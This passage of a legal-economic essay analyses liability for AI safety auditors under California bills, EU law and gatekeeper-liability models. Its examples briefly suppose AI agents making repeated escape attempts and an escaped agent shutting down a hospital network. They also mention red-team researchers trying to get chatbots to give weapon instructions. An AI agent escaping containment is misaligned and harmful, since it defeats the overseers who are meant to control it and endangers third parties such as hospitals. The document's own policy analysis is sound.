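AB 1405 might still help a claimant prove negligence. California courts presume that a person was negligent if they broke a statute and harmed someone it was meant to protect, in a way it was meant to prevent. A patient could argue that the ban on auditors assessing their own work exists partly to protect people like her. A court might answer that the ban is meant to protect the companies that buy audits. Even with the presumption, she would probably have to show separately that the auditor owed her a duty.

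### How SB 813 lost its immunity clause

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of his bill SB 813 with a plan for private regulators of AI. Under this early version of the plan, the attorney general would designate organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model caused harm, its developer would have a complete defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

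The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrated the bill's effect with the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the software's developer, even though the company was negligent.

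Supporters, including academics and civil society experts, thought independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency could. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

Legislative staff, who cited no data, predicted in the committee's analysis that immunity would discourage companies from examining certified models, because a company unaware of a danger could hardly be accused of intending the harm. They also predicted that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. The worst penalty a certifier faced under the bill was losing its designation.

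The original defence applied to any civil action over injury or damage caused by a certified model, not just actions against developers, and the committee read it as protecting "any party". A certifier that had carelessly approved a model might therefore have avoided liability by citing its own certificate.

McNerney agreed to weaken the clause after the committee objected. The next version created a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant produced evidence against it. This protected only developers, and it gave them little protection. A claimant in a negligence case normally has to prove carelessness anyway, and under the committee's amendment any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it. If a patient's expert testified that the developer had ignored an agent's repeated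 escape attempts, that would probably overcome the presumption, and the case would proceed as an ordinary negligence trial.

According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), a Senate committee held the bill in May 2025, and McNerney amended it again in January 2026. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill then lost both the presumption and the plan for private regulators. The enacted law instead makes the fact that someone performed an audit under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI.

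Lawyers writing on Mondaq called the clause's exact meaning unclear but suggested that courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause may add little to existing law, since courts could already consider whether a company followed industry standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025. It also doesn't require that an audit count in the company's favor. If the company shows the jury that it commissioned an audit, the patient's lawyer will ask what the auditor found and whether anyone fixed it.

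The clause doesn't protect auditors, since checking a model isn't developing, modifying or using it. SB 813 separately provides that it does not establish liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", but a claimant can still argue under ordinary law that an auditor was careless.

Protecting an AI developer from lawsuits has a very different effect from protecting its auditor. Suppose a careless developer and a careless auditor could both have prevented a patient's $10 million injury, and without legal protection she could win against either. If the law protects only the developer, she will sue the auditor, who may have far less money. If it protects only the auditor, she can still recover from the developer, which then has some reason to hire an auditor who will find problems before they hurt anyone. If it protects both, she bears the whole loss. SB 813's first version came close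 to protecting both, while the enacted law leaves both open to lawsuits.

### Deadlines and what may follow

Newsom soon moved up deadlines in both laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. The agency must open the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months earlier than AB 1405 required. Mondaq's summary gives both 1 May and 1 December for the registry, but the order sets 1 December. The order doesn't change when registration becomes compulsory, so auditors can keep working without registering throughout 2028.

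The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026. They will have to choose the auditors before California has published any criteria for judging their expertise.

The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026, and the agency published them that day in the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a much stricter system than SB 813. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Officials could order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

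Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, verification organizations would need a licence. They would turn the state's standards into tests, assess companies continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. An auditor's warning would therefore reach someone with the power to act on it, even if the company's board ignored it.

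The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quoted Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so they can keep working with them. State assignment would reduce that pressure without changing anyone's liability. It might make auditors more candid than the threat of damages would, at least if they are non-profits with few assets. However, an assigned auditor would still depend on the company for access and explanations.

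None of the proposals in the governor's announcement addresses whether auditors should pay damages or carry insurance. But compulsory reporting to the state could bring auditors under section 552's rule on public duties, which would let more people sue them. A legislature that wanted to prevent or encourage such lawsuits would need to say so explicitly.

The recommendations have no legal force yet. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported in late November that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office.

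### Other laws on AI auditors

Illinois's SB 315, which provides for annual audits from 2028, gives auditors an easier task than a proposed Massachusetts law would. Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article, explains that companies in Illinois write their own safety frameworks and a third party reports on whether they comply. The Massachusetts bill would require outside evaluators to test the models themselves three times a year. Anthropic supports that bill, but OpenAI has endorsed only a narrower version.

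An auditor in Illinois compares a company's conduct with a framework the company wrote, so the auditor might not examine a danger that the framework leaves out. An evaluator in Massachusetts would have to judge what a model can do, which is harder to get right. The Massachusetts evaluation would be more useful, but it would also give claimants more mistakes to sue over.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have penalized dishonest auditors directly. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to hire an outside auditor every year, and would have prohibited the auditor from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in its report. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. Careless errors would not have broken this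 rule, so an auditor who suspected a problem would have had some reason not to confirm it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, notified bodies must approve some high-risk AI systems, such as certain AI in medical devices, before companies can sell them. Article 31 requires these bodies to be independent of the companies they assess and to carry "appropriate" liability insurance, unless their country accepts the liability itself. Governments can fine a notified body that breaks its duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. General-purpose models such as those OpenAI and Anthropic sell do not need a notified body's approval.

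The insurance makes it more likely that a victim who wins will get paid, but it doesn't determine who wins. In the case about TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants, the EU's highest court refused to infer a right to compensation from a similar insurance requirement. Insurance might affect how carefully notified bodies work, because an insurer can inspect a body's methods before covering it and charge more if they look poor.

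Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year, give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and answer its questions. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the 12 months before the audit and must promise not to in the 12 months afterwards. After ten consecutive years, the company has to find another auditor. The company must publish the audit report, with confidential information removed if necessary. The article sets no fine for auditors and doesn't mention their civil liability, so whether anyone can sue them depends on national law.

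| Law | The auditor's main duties | Penalty for the auditor | Insurance | Protection from lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Register, stay independent, disclose gaps, keep records for ten years | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | Not required | None |
| California SB 813 | Meet criteria for expertise and independence, report annually on methods and funding | Suspension or loss of the credential | Not required | None |
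| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Audit compliance each year, make no knowing misrepresentation | Up to $50,000 for a first violation, more for later ones | Not required | None |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Assess certain high-risk systems, stay independent | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and possible loss of status | Required unless the state accepts liability | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | Audit the platform each year, stay independent, give a written opinion | None in Article 37 | Not required | None |

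None of these laws protects auditors from lawsuits, but legislators may have left the question of liability to the courts rather than decided that auditors should be liable. Auditors could also owe damages for negligence, which the table doesn't include, and a single judgment could be far larger than any fine in it.

### Safe harbours for researchers

Independent researchers who test AI models, often without the developer's permission, face a different legal risk. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give instructions for a weapon may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close their account or sue. Someone who gets around a technical barrier might also face a claim under American laws against computer hacking or defeating copy protection. A safe harbour would protect researchers from these consequences if they worked in good faith, for example by avoiding harm to other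 users and reporting their findings to the company before publishing them.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith computer security research under the main federal hacking statute. Companies can still sue researchers, and testing an AI system for bias or dangerous advice may not count as security research.

Under this kind of safe harbour, the company gives up claims against people who breach its terms while looking for problems, and the public may learn about a danger. Researchers generally haven't promised anyone that the model is safe, so a researcher who tests it for a week and finds nothing hasn't given a hospital a reason to connect its systems to the model.

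Immunity for careless audits would take away a legal claim from people who might have been harmed because the company or its customers trusted the auditor's opinion. It would also weaken one of the auditor's reasons to look for problems, since failing to look would be less risky. A safe harbour for researchers can have the opposite effect because it reduces the risk of searching.

An organisation such as METR might need legal protection for its testing without having a good claim to protection for the opinions it publishes about risk. Its tests could break a company's rules if the company hadn't agreed to them. A statute could protect METR from a lawsuit over how it tested a model and still let someone sue if it carelessly reported that a dangerous model was safe. Similarly, a safe harbour for testing shouldn't cover a researcher whose own agent escapes during an experiment and shuts down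 a hospital, because the law can protect the search for dangers without making strangers bear the harm it causes.

### What negligence means without a professional standard

A claimant who can sue an AI auditor still has to show what a reasonable auditor would have done. Accountants have detailed auditing standards, which courts use as evidence of reasonable care. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An auditor accused of ignoring such standards could therefore argue that no appropriate ones were available.

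AB 1405 contains the clearest rules a court could use. A judge can decide without an expert whether an auditor assessed its own work or failed to disclose that the company had refused it access to the logs. But these rules concern independence and honesty, and provide little guidance on how hard an auditor should search.

A court could also compare the auditor's work with the procedure it filed with the registry. That procedure must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of the auditor's methods, and the state will publish registration information. If the procedure says that two people review every flagged transcript, but they read only 200 of 5,000, the claimant would have a simple argument that the auditor fell short of its own standard. A breach would be harder to prove if the auditor had promised only to review "an appropriate sample", so the rule may encourage vague procedures.

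The International Organization for Standardization's AI management standard and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework offer some general guidance. Both mostly describe how an organisation should run its processes, and neither specifies how many transcripts an auditor should read before reporting that a monitor works.

Expert witnesses could describe what other evaluators do, but the field is small, and many qualified experts may have worked with the defendant or competed against it. A common practice can also be inadequate. In the T.J. Hooper case (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs at the time did not carry radios. An AI auditor might likewise be negligent for spending only two days on site, even if its competitors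 did the same.

If no useful practice exists, a court can compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the T.J. Hooper opinion, set out in 1947, a person is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

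At five minutes each and $200 an hour, reading the 4,800 flagged transcripts that the auditor left unread would have taken 400 hours and cost $80,000. If a break-in would cost $100 million and reading the transcripts would have lowered its probability by 0.5 percentage points, the expected benefit would have been $500,000, and the auditor should have read them. If the reduction would have been only 0.05 percentage points, the expected benefit would have been $50,000, and the auditor could reasonably have stopped. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability well enough to tell these two cases apart, and a jury that already knows about the break-in will probably guess too high.

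One proposal to supply the missing standards was removed from SB 813 before the bill passed. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version in which the state would have published an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems that substantially exceeded the minimum requirements. Graded standards would have made an auditor's opinion easier to interpret, because an auditor who approved a model at the minimum level would not have vouched for anything more. But the standards would have applied to models, not auditors, so a court would still have needed to decide how thoroughly an auditor must check whether a model meets them.

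The executive order raised the possibility of letting verification organizations decide which standards were adequate for checking companies' safety reports. That would draw on the people who know most about testing models, but it would also let auditors influence the standard courts use to judge whether they were careless. The November recommendations would have the state set baseline standards. Until someone sets them, auditors can't be sure that any amount of work will be enough, and careless ones can argue that they broke no recognized rule.

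## What economic models predict when liability is lowered

Economists often predict how hard an auditor will work by assuming that it chooses the audit that minimizes the cost of the work plus the damages it expects to pay. On that assumption, a huge cut in liability can leave audits as thorough as before, while a small further cut makes them careless. If an overseer is liable only for ignoring problems they already know about, a cut can encourage them to investigate more. The following example uses invented numbers to show how each prediction arises and the assumptions behind it.

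### An auditor that pays for every missed flaw

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI company's containment controls have a serious flaw. A cheap audit costs the auditor $0.2 million and misses half of these flaws. A thorough audit costs $1 million and misses a tenth of them. Under strict liability, the auditor pays an amount L whenever it misses a flaw, however careful it was.

The chance that a flaw exists and the auditor misses it is 5% with the cheap audit and 1% with the thorough one. The auditor's expected cost, in millions of dollars, is therefore 0.2 + 0.05L for the cheap audit and 1 + 0.01L for the thorough one. The thorough audit costs $0.8 million more and saves 0.04L in expected damages, so it is worthwhile for the auditor when L exceeds $20 million.

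| Payment for each miss (L) | Expected cost of the cheap audit | Expected cost of the thorough audit | The auditor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $25.2 million | $6 million | Thorough |
| $25 million | $1.45 million | $1.25 million | Thorough |
| $10 million | $0.7 million | $1.1 million | Cheap |

The auditor does the same audit whether its liability, L, is $500 million or $25 million. If L is cut to $10 million, the auditor switches to the cheaper audit, and the chance of missing a flaw rises from 1% to 5%.

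The auditor won't take the job for less than its expected cost. With $500 million of liability, it needs a fee of at least $6 million, of which $5 million covers expected damages. If a cap lowers its liability to $25 million, it will do the same work for $1.25 million. That is a good argument for a cap, because more companies might buy an audit at the lower price. But victims would receive $4.75 million less from the auditor on average.

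These results depend on the auditor having only two options. Suppose it could also do an exhaustive audit that costs $3 million and misses only 2% of flaws. The extra $2 million would be worth spending if L exceeded $250 million, so cutting L from $500 million to $25 million would now make the auditor less careful. Real auditors can vary their effort in many small ways, so a large cut is more likely to reduce their effort than the two-option example suggests.

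The threshold also depends on how much better the thorough audit is. If the thorough audit missed 40% of flaws instead of 10%, L would have to exceed $80 million to make it worthwhile. Liability may therefore do little to encourage careful AI audits while testing methods are unreliable, because the extra work may find few extra flaws.

The example also assumes that every missed flaw causes harm and leads to a successful claim. If only one in five did, damages would have to exceed $100 million per claim for the auditor to choose thorough work.

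An auditor that misses a flaw may also lose future clients. If each miss cost it $12 million in lost business, it would stay thorough even if damages were only $10 million. In *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, Partnoy (2004) warned against relying on reputation, arguing that a professional firm may treat it like any other asset and use it up when that is profitable.

### Auditors that can't afford to pay

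An auditor with $10 million of assets can't lose more than that, so it behaves as if its liability were $10 million. It does the cheap audit even if a court could order it to pay $500 million.

The poorer auditor can also charge less. With L at $500 million, it would accept a fee of $0.7 million, while a rival rich enough to pay the damages would need $6 million. A client that cared mainly about price would choose the poorer auditor, so very high liability could move work to the auditors it influences least. Capping L at $25 million would reduce the difference in fees from $5.3 million to $0.55 million, and some clients might then choose the richer, more thorough auditor. The cap could therefore improve the average audit without making any individual auditor more careful.

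A legislature could instead require auditors to carry $25 million of insurance. If the insurer paid every claim in full and never examined the auditor's methods, the auditor would have no financial reason to do more than the cheap audit. But if the insurer checked, it could charge an auditor $1.25 million for coverage if it did cheap audits and $0.25 million if it did thorough ones. The auditor would then save $1 million in premiums by spending an extra $0.8 million on the work.

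*Securitizing Audit Failure Risk* (2007) reports that supporters of liability caps often argue that insurance against catastrophic audit failures is scarce or unavailable, which forces auditing firms to insure themselves through affiliated companies. Self-insurance keeps the firm's own money at stake, but only as much as the firm has set aside.

### Negligence and courts that make mistakes

Now suppose that the auditor pays only if it was negligent, and that courts require a thorough audit and always recognise one. A thorough auditor then owes nothing, even when it misses a flaw, so it can charge $1 million however large L is.

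How much the careless auditor pays depends on how courts calculate damages. If it pays for every flaw it missed, it expects to pay 0.05L, and thorough work is worthwhile once L exceeds $16 million. If it pays only for flaws that a thorough audit would have caught, it expects to pay 0.04L, and the threshold is $20 million, as under strict liability. Negligence and strict liability can therefore produce equally careful audits. Hua and Spier (2023) found a similar result for online platforms in *Platform Safety*. In their model, both rules led to efficient precautions as long as consumers paid a positive price.

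The best argument for capping negligence damages is that a cap could make thorough audits cheaper, since auditors pass the cost of damages on to their clients. If courts never made mistakes, a thorough auditor would have no damages to pass on, so a cap couldn't lower its prices. The case for a cap therefore depends mainly on courts' mistakes and the cost of litigation.

Courts seem likely to make mistakes in judging AI audits because there are no professional standards. Suppose a court finds the auditor negligent in half of the misses that follow a cheap audit and a fifth of those that follow a thorough one. Expected damages are then 0.025L for the cheap audit and 0.002L for the thorough one, so L must exceed about $35 million to make the thorough audit worthwhile. A $25 million cap would therefore be too low, although it was high enough under strict liability.

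Even if courts decided cases by coin toss, an auditor would still have some reason to be careful, because a thorough auditor has fewer misses to defend. The threshold would then be $40 million.

Courts' mistakes can also make auditors do too much. Suppose a missed flaw causes $100 million of harm, and the auditor can pay $0.3 million for a second team to review its work. The review lowers the chance of a miss from 1% to 0.9%, which prevents only $0.1 million of expected harm, so it isn't worth the money. But if the review also lowers the chance that a court will call the audit negligent after a miss from 50% to 10%, the auditor's expected damages fall from $0.5 million to $0.09 million, and it will pay for the review mainly to protect itself in court.

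Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out when each effect is stronger, in a working paper that preceded their article *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In their model, someone chooses how careless to be, written x. The expected harm to others is H(x), and F(x) is the chance that a court will find that much carelessness unlawful. At the level that is best for society, x*, a little more carelessness changes the person's own expected profit by

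[1 − F(x*)] H′(x*) − F′(x*) H(x*)

where the prime marks mean the rate at which a quantity rises as carelessness rises. The expression [1 − F(x*)] H′(x*) is the extra harm that other people will bear because a court may let the careless person off. It encourages too little care. The expression F′(x*) H(x*) is the extra risk of having to pay for all of the harm, including harm that would have happened anyway, and it encourages too much care. If the total is positive, people take too little care, and if it is negative, they take too much.

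If courts award damages only for the harm that the carelessness added, someone who falls just below the legal standard owes almost nothing. The incentive to take too much care then disappears, and legal uncertainty leads only to too little care.

Calfee and Craswell showed that courts' errors may change incentives on average, even if courts are too harsh as often as they are too lenient. People are most likely to take too little care when the right amount of care would reduce the risk of an accident almost to zero. This might apply to controls on a very dangerous AI model, where even a small chance of escape is unacceptable. But the model assumes that people care only about average profits and losses, so someone who especially fears a ruinous judgment will take more care than it predicts.

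A traditional recommendation is to multiply damages when wrongdoers often escape, so that someone with a 25% chance of being caught pays four times the harm. Calfee and Craswell also found that, in their model, this works if courts award only the added harm. If courts award the full harm, the right multiplier is smaller and may even be less than one, so reducing damages could correct excessive care. To choose a multiplier, a legislature would have to know how courts were likely to judge different amounts of work, and there are no rulings on AI safety audits to learn from.

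It could clarify the standard instead. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that reducing legal uncertainty tends to make people comply more and leaves them better off. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) concludes that more uncertainty harms firms when bigger violations are more likely to lead to enforcement. If the worst AI audits attract the most lawsuits, auditors themselves might benefit from a clear rule about how many transcripts to read.

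### When finding a flaw creates liability

The auditor in these examples pays for flaws it didn't find, while an overseer under a bad-faith standard pays mainly for problems they knew about and ignored.

Suppose a director on the AI company's safety committee can order the thorough audit at the company's expense. The audit has a 9% chance of finding a flaw, and managers fail to repair a third of the flaws that auditors find. The director must pay L if she knew about a flaw that went unrepaired. She therefore expects to pay 0.03L in damages if she orders the audit, or $0.75 million if L is $25 million, and nothing if she doesn't. Yet the audit would reduce the chance that a flaw remains in the system from 10% to 4%.

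Suppose her conscience and reputation still make the audit worth $0.4 million to her. She will order it if 0.03L is less than $0.4 million, that is, if L is below about $13 million. Cutting L from $25 million to $10 million would therefore lead her to order the audit, although the same cut made the auditor under strict liability do worse work.

Lowering L wouldn't help if the director had no reason of her own to look, because she would gain nothing from the audit even if L were zero.

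The audit's cost to her also depends on her power to order repairs. If she could get managers to repair 90% of the flaws, the audit would cost her only 0.009L. An outside auditor usually has no such power, so this kind of rule could discourage an auditor even more than a director, unless the law treats a clear warning to the board as enough.

A duty to look for flaws can remove the advantage of ignorance, but only if the law specifies how thoroughly the overseer must search. The table shows the director's expected damages under different rules. The cheap audit finds half of all flaws, and managers again leave a third of those unrepaired.

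| Rule | No audit | Cheap audit | Thorough audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pays only for known flaws that nobody repaired | 0 | 0.017L | 0.03L |
| She also pays for every flaw if she ordered no audit | 0.10L | 0.017L | 0.03L |
| She also pays for flaws she missed unless the audit was thorough | 0.10L | 0.067L | 0.03L |

If any audit satisfies the duty, a board-level overseer chooses the cheap one, because it finds fewer flaws that managers might leave unrepaired, and she chooses the thorough one only if the duty requires it. Delaware's oversight duty comes closer to accepting any audit, because it asks only for a good-faith attempt. Directors can breach it by failing to set up a reporting system or by ignoring the system's warnings. Section 11 of the Securities Act instead requires a reasonable investigation. *IPO Gatekeeper Liability* (2025) notes that this requirement also applies to the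 investment banks that sell a company's shares.

In the table, courts always discover a failure to look for flaws. If they discovered it less than 30% of the time, and always held her liable for known, unrepaired flaws, ordering no audit would again cost her less than ordering the thorough one.

Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that when a company must pay for its employees' crimes, monitoring staff prevents some crimes but also creates evidence that can be used against the company when others occur.

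The same thing could happen to the AI company in the example. Suppose victims can always prove that the company was responsible for their harm if it has a written record of the flaw, but only a fifth of the time if it doesn't. If the company doesn't look for flaws, it expects to pay 0.02L in damages. If it orders the thorough audit, the chance of a harmful flaw falls from 10% to 4%, but that 4% includes a 3% chance of a flaw with a written record, so the company's expected damages rise to 0.032L.

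Halving damages for everyone doesn't solve this problem, because looking would still cost the company more (0.016L) than not looking (0.01L). If damages are halved only for companies that look and report what they find, looking would cost 0.016L and not looking 0.02L, which solves the problem if L is large enough for the difference to cover the audit. With L at $500 million, the company would save $2 million by looking, which is more than the audit costs.

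In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Arlen and Kraakman compared strict liability with rules that reduce a company's liability if it has a compliance programme or reports wrongdoing. In a Corporate Crime Reporter interview, *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen said that prosecutors often need evidence from the company to convict individuals, and that strict liability "will not induce firms to self report and cooperate".

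Severe penalties might discourage monitoring inside an auditing firm as well. Hamdani and Klement concluded this about penalties that threaten a professional firm's survival, citing the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as an example.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. He therefore wants government agencies or neutral outside experts to make sure that developers investigate. But if the outside experts are also liable for problems they find and can't get anyone to fix, they have the same reason not to look.

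One way to protect gatekeepers is to let them discharge their duty by reporting. Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels proposed requiring gatekeepers to report any suspicion about a client to a regulator, and then giving them immunity from lawsuits over what they reported as long as they continued to act in good faith. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch (2017) supported the idea because professionals would find it harder to avoid a duty triggered by mere suspicion, but he worried about how courts would interpret the immunity. If courts read it narrowly, someone who reported a suspicion would have admitted seeing a red flag, and might have to investigate more thoroughly than before to avoid liability. A broad reading would give that person less reason to keep investigating after filing the report.

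An AI auditor with broad immunity might do only the $0.2 million audit and report a vague suspicion about every client. Requiring the auditor to describe a specific flaw and the evidence for it would make that harder.

### Gatekeepers as insurers

Whether a gatekeeper should pay for a client's misconduct at all is a separate question. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) had in mind people who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, which an AI auditor often can't do. In the example, the thorough audit has a 9% chance of finding a flaw, compared with 5% for the cheap one. But if managers repair only two-thirds of the flaws that auditors find, switching to the thorough audit lowers the chance of harm by only 2.7 percentage points.

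Tuch considers gatekeeper liability justified only if adding it to the liability of the companies and individuals that commit misconduct prevents that misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives. He thinks this is very difficult to establish.

Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, worried that higher fees might drive away the wrong clients. Suppose half of AI companies are careful, with a 2% chance of a flaw, and half are reckless, with an 18% chance. When L is $500 million, a thorough audit costs the auditor $2 million in work and expected damages for a careful company and $10 million for a reckless one. An auditor that can't tell them apart charges both the average, $6 million. If an audit is worth $5 million to the careful company, it stops buying one.

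With L at $25 million, the careful company would be overcharged by only $0.2 million. This is another argument for a cap, but it only holds if the auditor can't judge its clients. Hamdani pointed out that liability also gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor clients and prevent misconduct. The problem is also smaller if the law makes every developer buy an audit.

In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Partnoy proposed that banks, accountants and lawyers should be strictly liable for a share of the damages their clients pay for securities fraud. Each would have to disclose its share, for example 10%, and the law would set a minimum of perhaps 1% to 5%. They could no longer defend themselves by showing that they had investigated carefully. Partnoy thought this would save the cost of arguing about whether they had. That is attractive for AI audits because nobody has agreed on what a careful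 audit involves.

John Coffee, another law professor, later suggested a version that instead limited the gatekeeper's payment to a multiple, such as ten times, of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client. According to Partnoy's reply, Coffee thought this version was less likely to bankrupt auditors. Coffee also doubted that auditors would agree to pay much more than the legal minimum, because only four large accounting firms remained and they had little reason to compete on liability. Managers might also prefer an auditor with a small share of the liability, because such an auditor would be more willing to tolerate risky practices. Partnoy gave this concern about managers as the main reason for having a legal minimum.

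Suppose that, in the example, a missed flaw makes the AI company pay its victims $500 million. Under Partnoy's rule, an auditor with a 5% share would pay $25 million, so it would do the thorough audit. With a 1% share, it would pay $5 million and do the cheap one. Under Coffee's rule, an auditor that charged $1.25 million would owe at most 10 times that, or $12.5 million, which is also too little to make the thorough audit worthwhile. The cap would have to be about 17 times the fee.

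Partnoy objected that a limit based on revenue ignores the size of the harm, so it would make auditors too careful about small frauds and not careful enough about enormous ones. Revenue would also be difficult to define, and an auditor that charged a risky client more would raise its own limit. Partnoy did not think his own rule would make auditors pay much more on average, since ten times the average audit fee was $13 million and settlements had recently averaged between about $15 million and $25 million.

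A revenue limit would work especially badly for a non-profit evaluator such as METR, which takes no payment for assessing risks. A limit of ten times revenue would be zero unless the law counted free use of a company's models as revenue. Partnoy's rule has a different weakness because it bases the auditor's share on the cash the client actually pays. If the AI company went bankrupt and paid its victims nothing, the auditor would owe nothing either.

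### Turning away risky clients

Auditors often warn that heavy liability will make them refuse risky clients. The example supports this warning if fees can't change. Suppose an auditor does thorough work for $2 million. If L is $500 million, it avoids a loss only on clients with at most a 2% chance of having a flaw. If L falls to $25 million, that limit rises to 40%.

But clients can offer higher fees. *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions* (Laux and Newman, 2009) models how liability affects the chance that an auditor will reject a good business. In the model, an entrepreneur needs money from investors, and the auditor spends time evaluating the business before deciding whether to accept it as a client.

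Laux and Newman found that higher damages can make an auditor less likely to reject a business. If L rises by $10 million in the example, the thorough auditor expects to pay investors another $0.1 million and raises its fee by the same amount. The investors expect to receive that $0.1 million, so they offer the entrepreneur better terms, and the savings can cover the higher fee. Laux and Newman call this the "triangle effect". Higher damages also lead to better audits, which help investors avoid bad projects. That makes the business more valuable if an auditor accepts it, so the entrepreneur raises the fee by more than the expected damages, and the auditor evaluates the business more carefully before deciding.

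Lawyers' fees, criminal penalties and damage to the auditor's reputation have the opposite effect, because they cost the auditor money that investors don't receive. If a missed flaw costs the auditor $5 million in legal fees, a thorough audit becomes $50,000 more expensive, but investors don't offer the entrepreneur better terms in return. The auditor then evaluates clients less carefully and rejects more good ones.

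Stricter law, meaning a higher chance that someone will sue the auditor and win, raises both damages and legal costs. Laux and Newman therefore predicted that auditors would reject the fewest good clients when the law is moderately strict, rather than very lenient or very harsh. In their model, increasing liability in any of these ways also improved the audits of accepted clients, under reasonable assumptions about the size of damages.

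A cap on damages and a reform that makes lawsuits cheaper both reduce the auditor's costs, but the cap could lead auditors to reject more clients, while cheaper lawsuits would lead them to reject fewer. In this model, both changes would reduce the quality of the audits.

The triangle effect requires that the people who receive the damages also do business with the client. It could apply to an AI company's investors, or to a hospital that will pay more for the company's software because the hospital could recover money from the auditor. It does not apply when an escaped agent shuts down the network of a hospital that has never dealt with the company. That hospital can't offer the company a better price in return for protection, so the company bears the auditor's higher fee itself. For harm to strangers, damages would therefore affect the auditor's choice of clients much as legal fees do, and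 a cap on damages could make auditors more willing to accept risky AI companies.

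## What experiments with auditors and jurors show

Researchers have tested the predictions of economic models by paying people to play auditors in laboratory games. In other experiments, people act as jurors and decide whether an auditor should pay damages for a failure. Researchers can change one detail at a time, so they can isolate the effect of a legal rule more easily than in studies of real audits. But the players risk very little money, and the jurors get a short summary instead of a weeks-long trial.

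### Laboratory markets for audits

*Uncertain Litigation Cost and Seller Behavior* describes a game in which players submit sealed offers to carry out an investigation, and whoever gets the job chooses low or high effort. Players in games of this kind don't examine any accounts; choosing high effort costs them more but lowers their risk of paying for a failure later. The researchers ran two experiments of six sessions each. They were concerned that auditors might focus on the direct cost of the work and give too little weight to the uncertain cost of a lawsuit. Such an auditor might choose the cheap audit in the last section's example even when liability was high enough to make the thorough one worthwhile.

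In theory, negligence and strict liability can produce equally careful audits. *Negligence Versus Strict Liability Regimes in Auditing* (Dopuch and King, 1990) compared the two rules in a laboratory experiment. *An Experimental Investigation of Auditors' Liability* (King and Schwartz, 2000) also compared them, but combined each rule with two ways of calculating damages. One compensated investors for their losses, and the other paid an amount that didn't depend on how much they had invested.

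The method of calculating damages affects how people who rely on the audit behave. An investor who can recover whatever she loses has little reason to limit her investment, but if she can recover only $60, she risks $40 by investing $100. Similarly, a hospital that expected an auditor to pay for any damage might connect more of its systems to an AI agent than it otherwise would.

King and Schwartz found that players departed from the theory's predictions. This is a reason to distrust precise thresholds, such as the $20 million of liability above which the auditor in the last section switched to thorough work. Even if real auditors respond to liability in the predicted direction, they might switch at a very different figure.

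Liability can also make an auditor's judgments harder. The accounting researcher Robert Bloomfield found that people acting as auditors had more trouble assessing the risk of fraud when their best strategy depended heavily on that assessment, especially when they faced high liability and the client had strong internal controls. The controls presumably made fraud seem unlikely, while the liability made even a small chance of it important. An AI auditor could easily face the same problem at a company with impressive monitoring. Higher damages might make that auditor work harder without helping it decide which controls to test.

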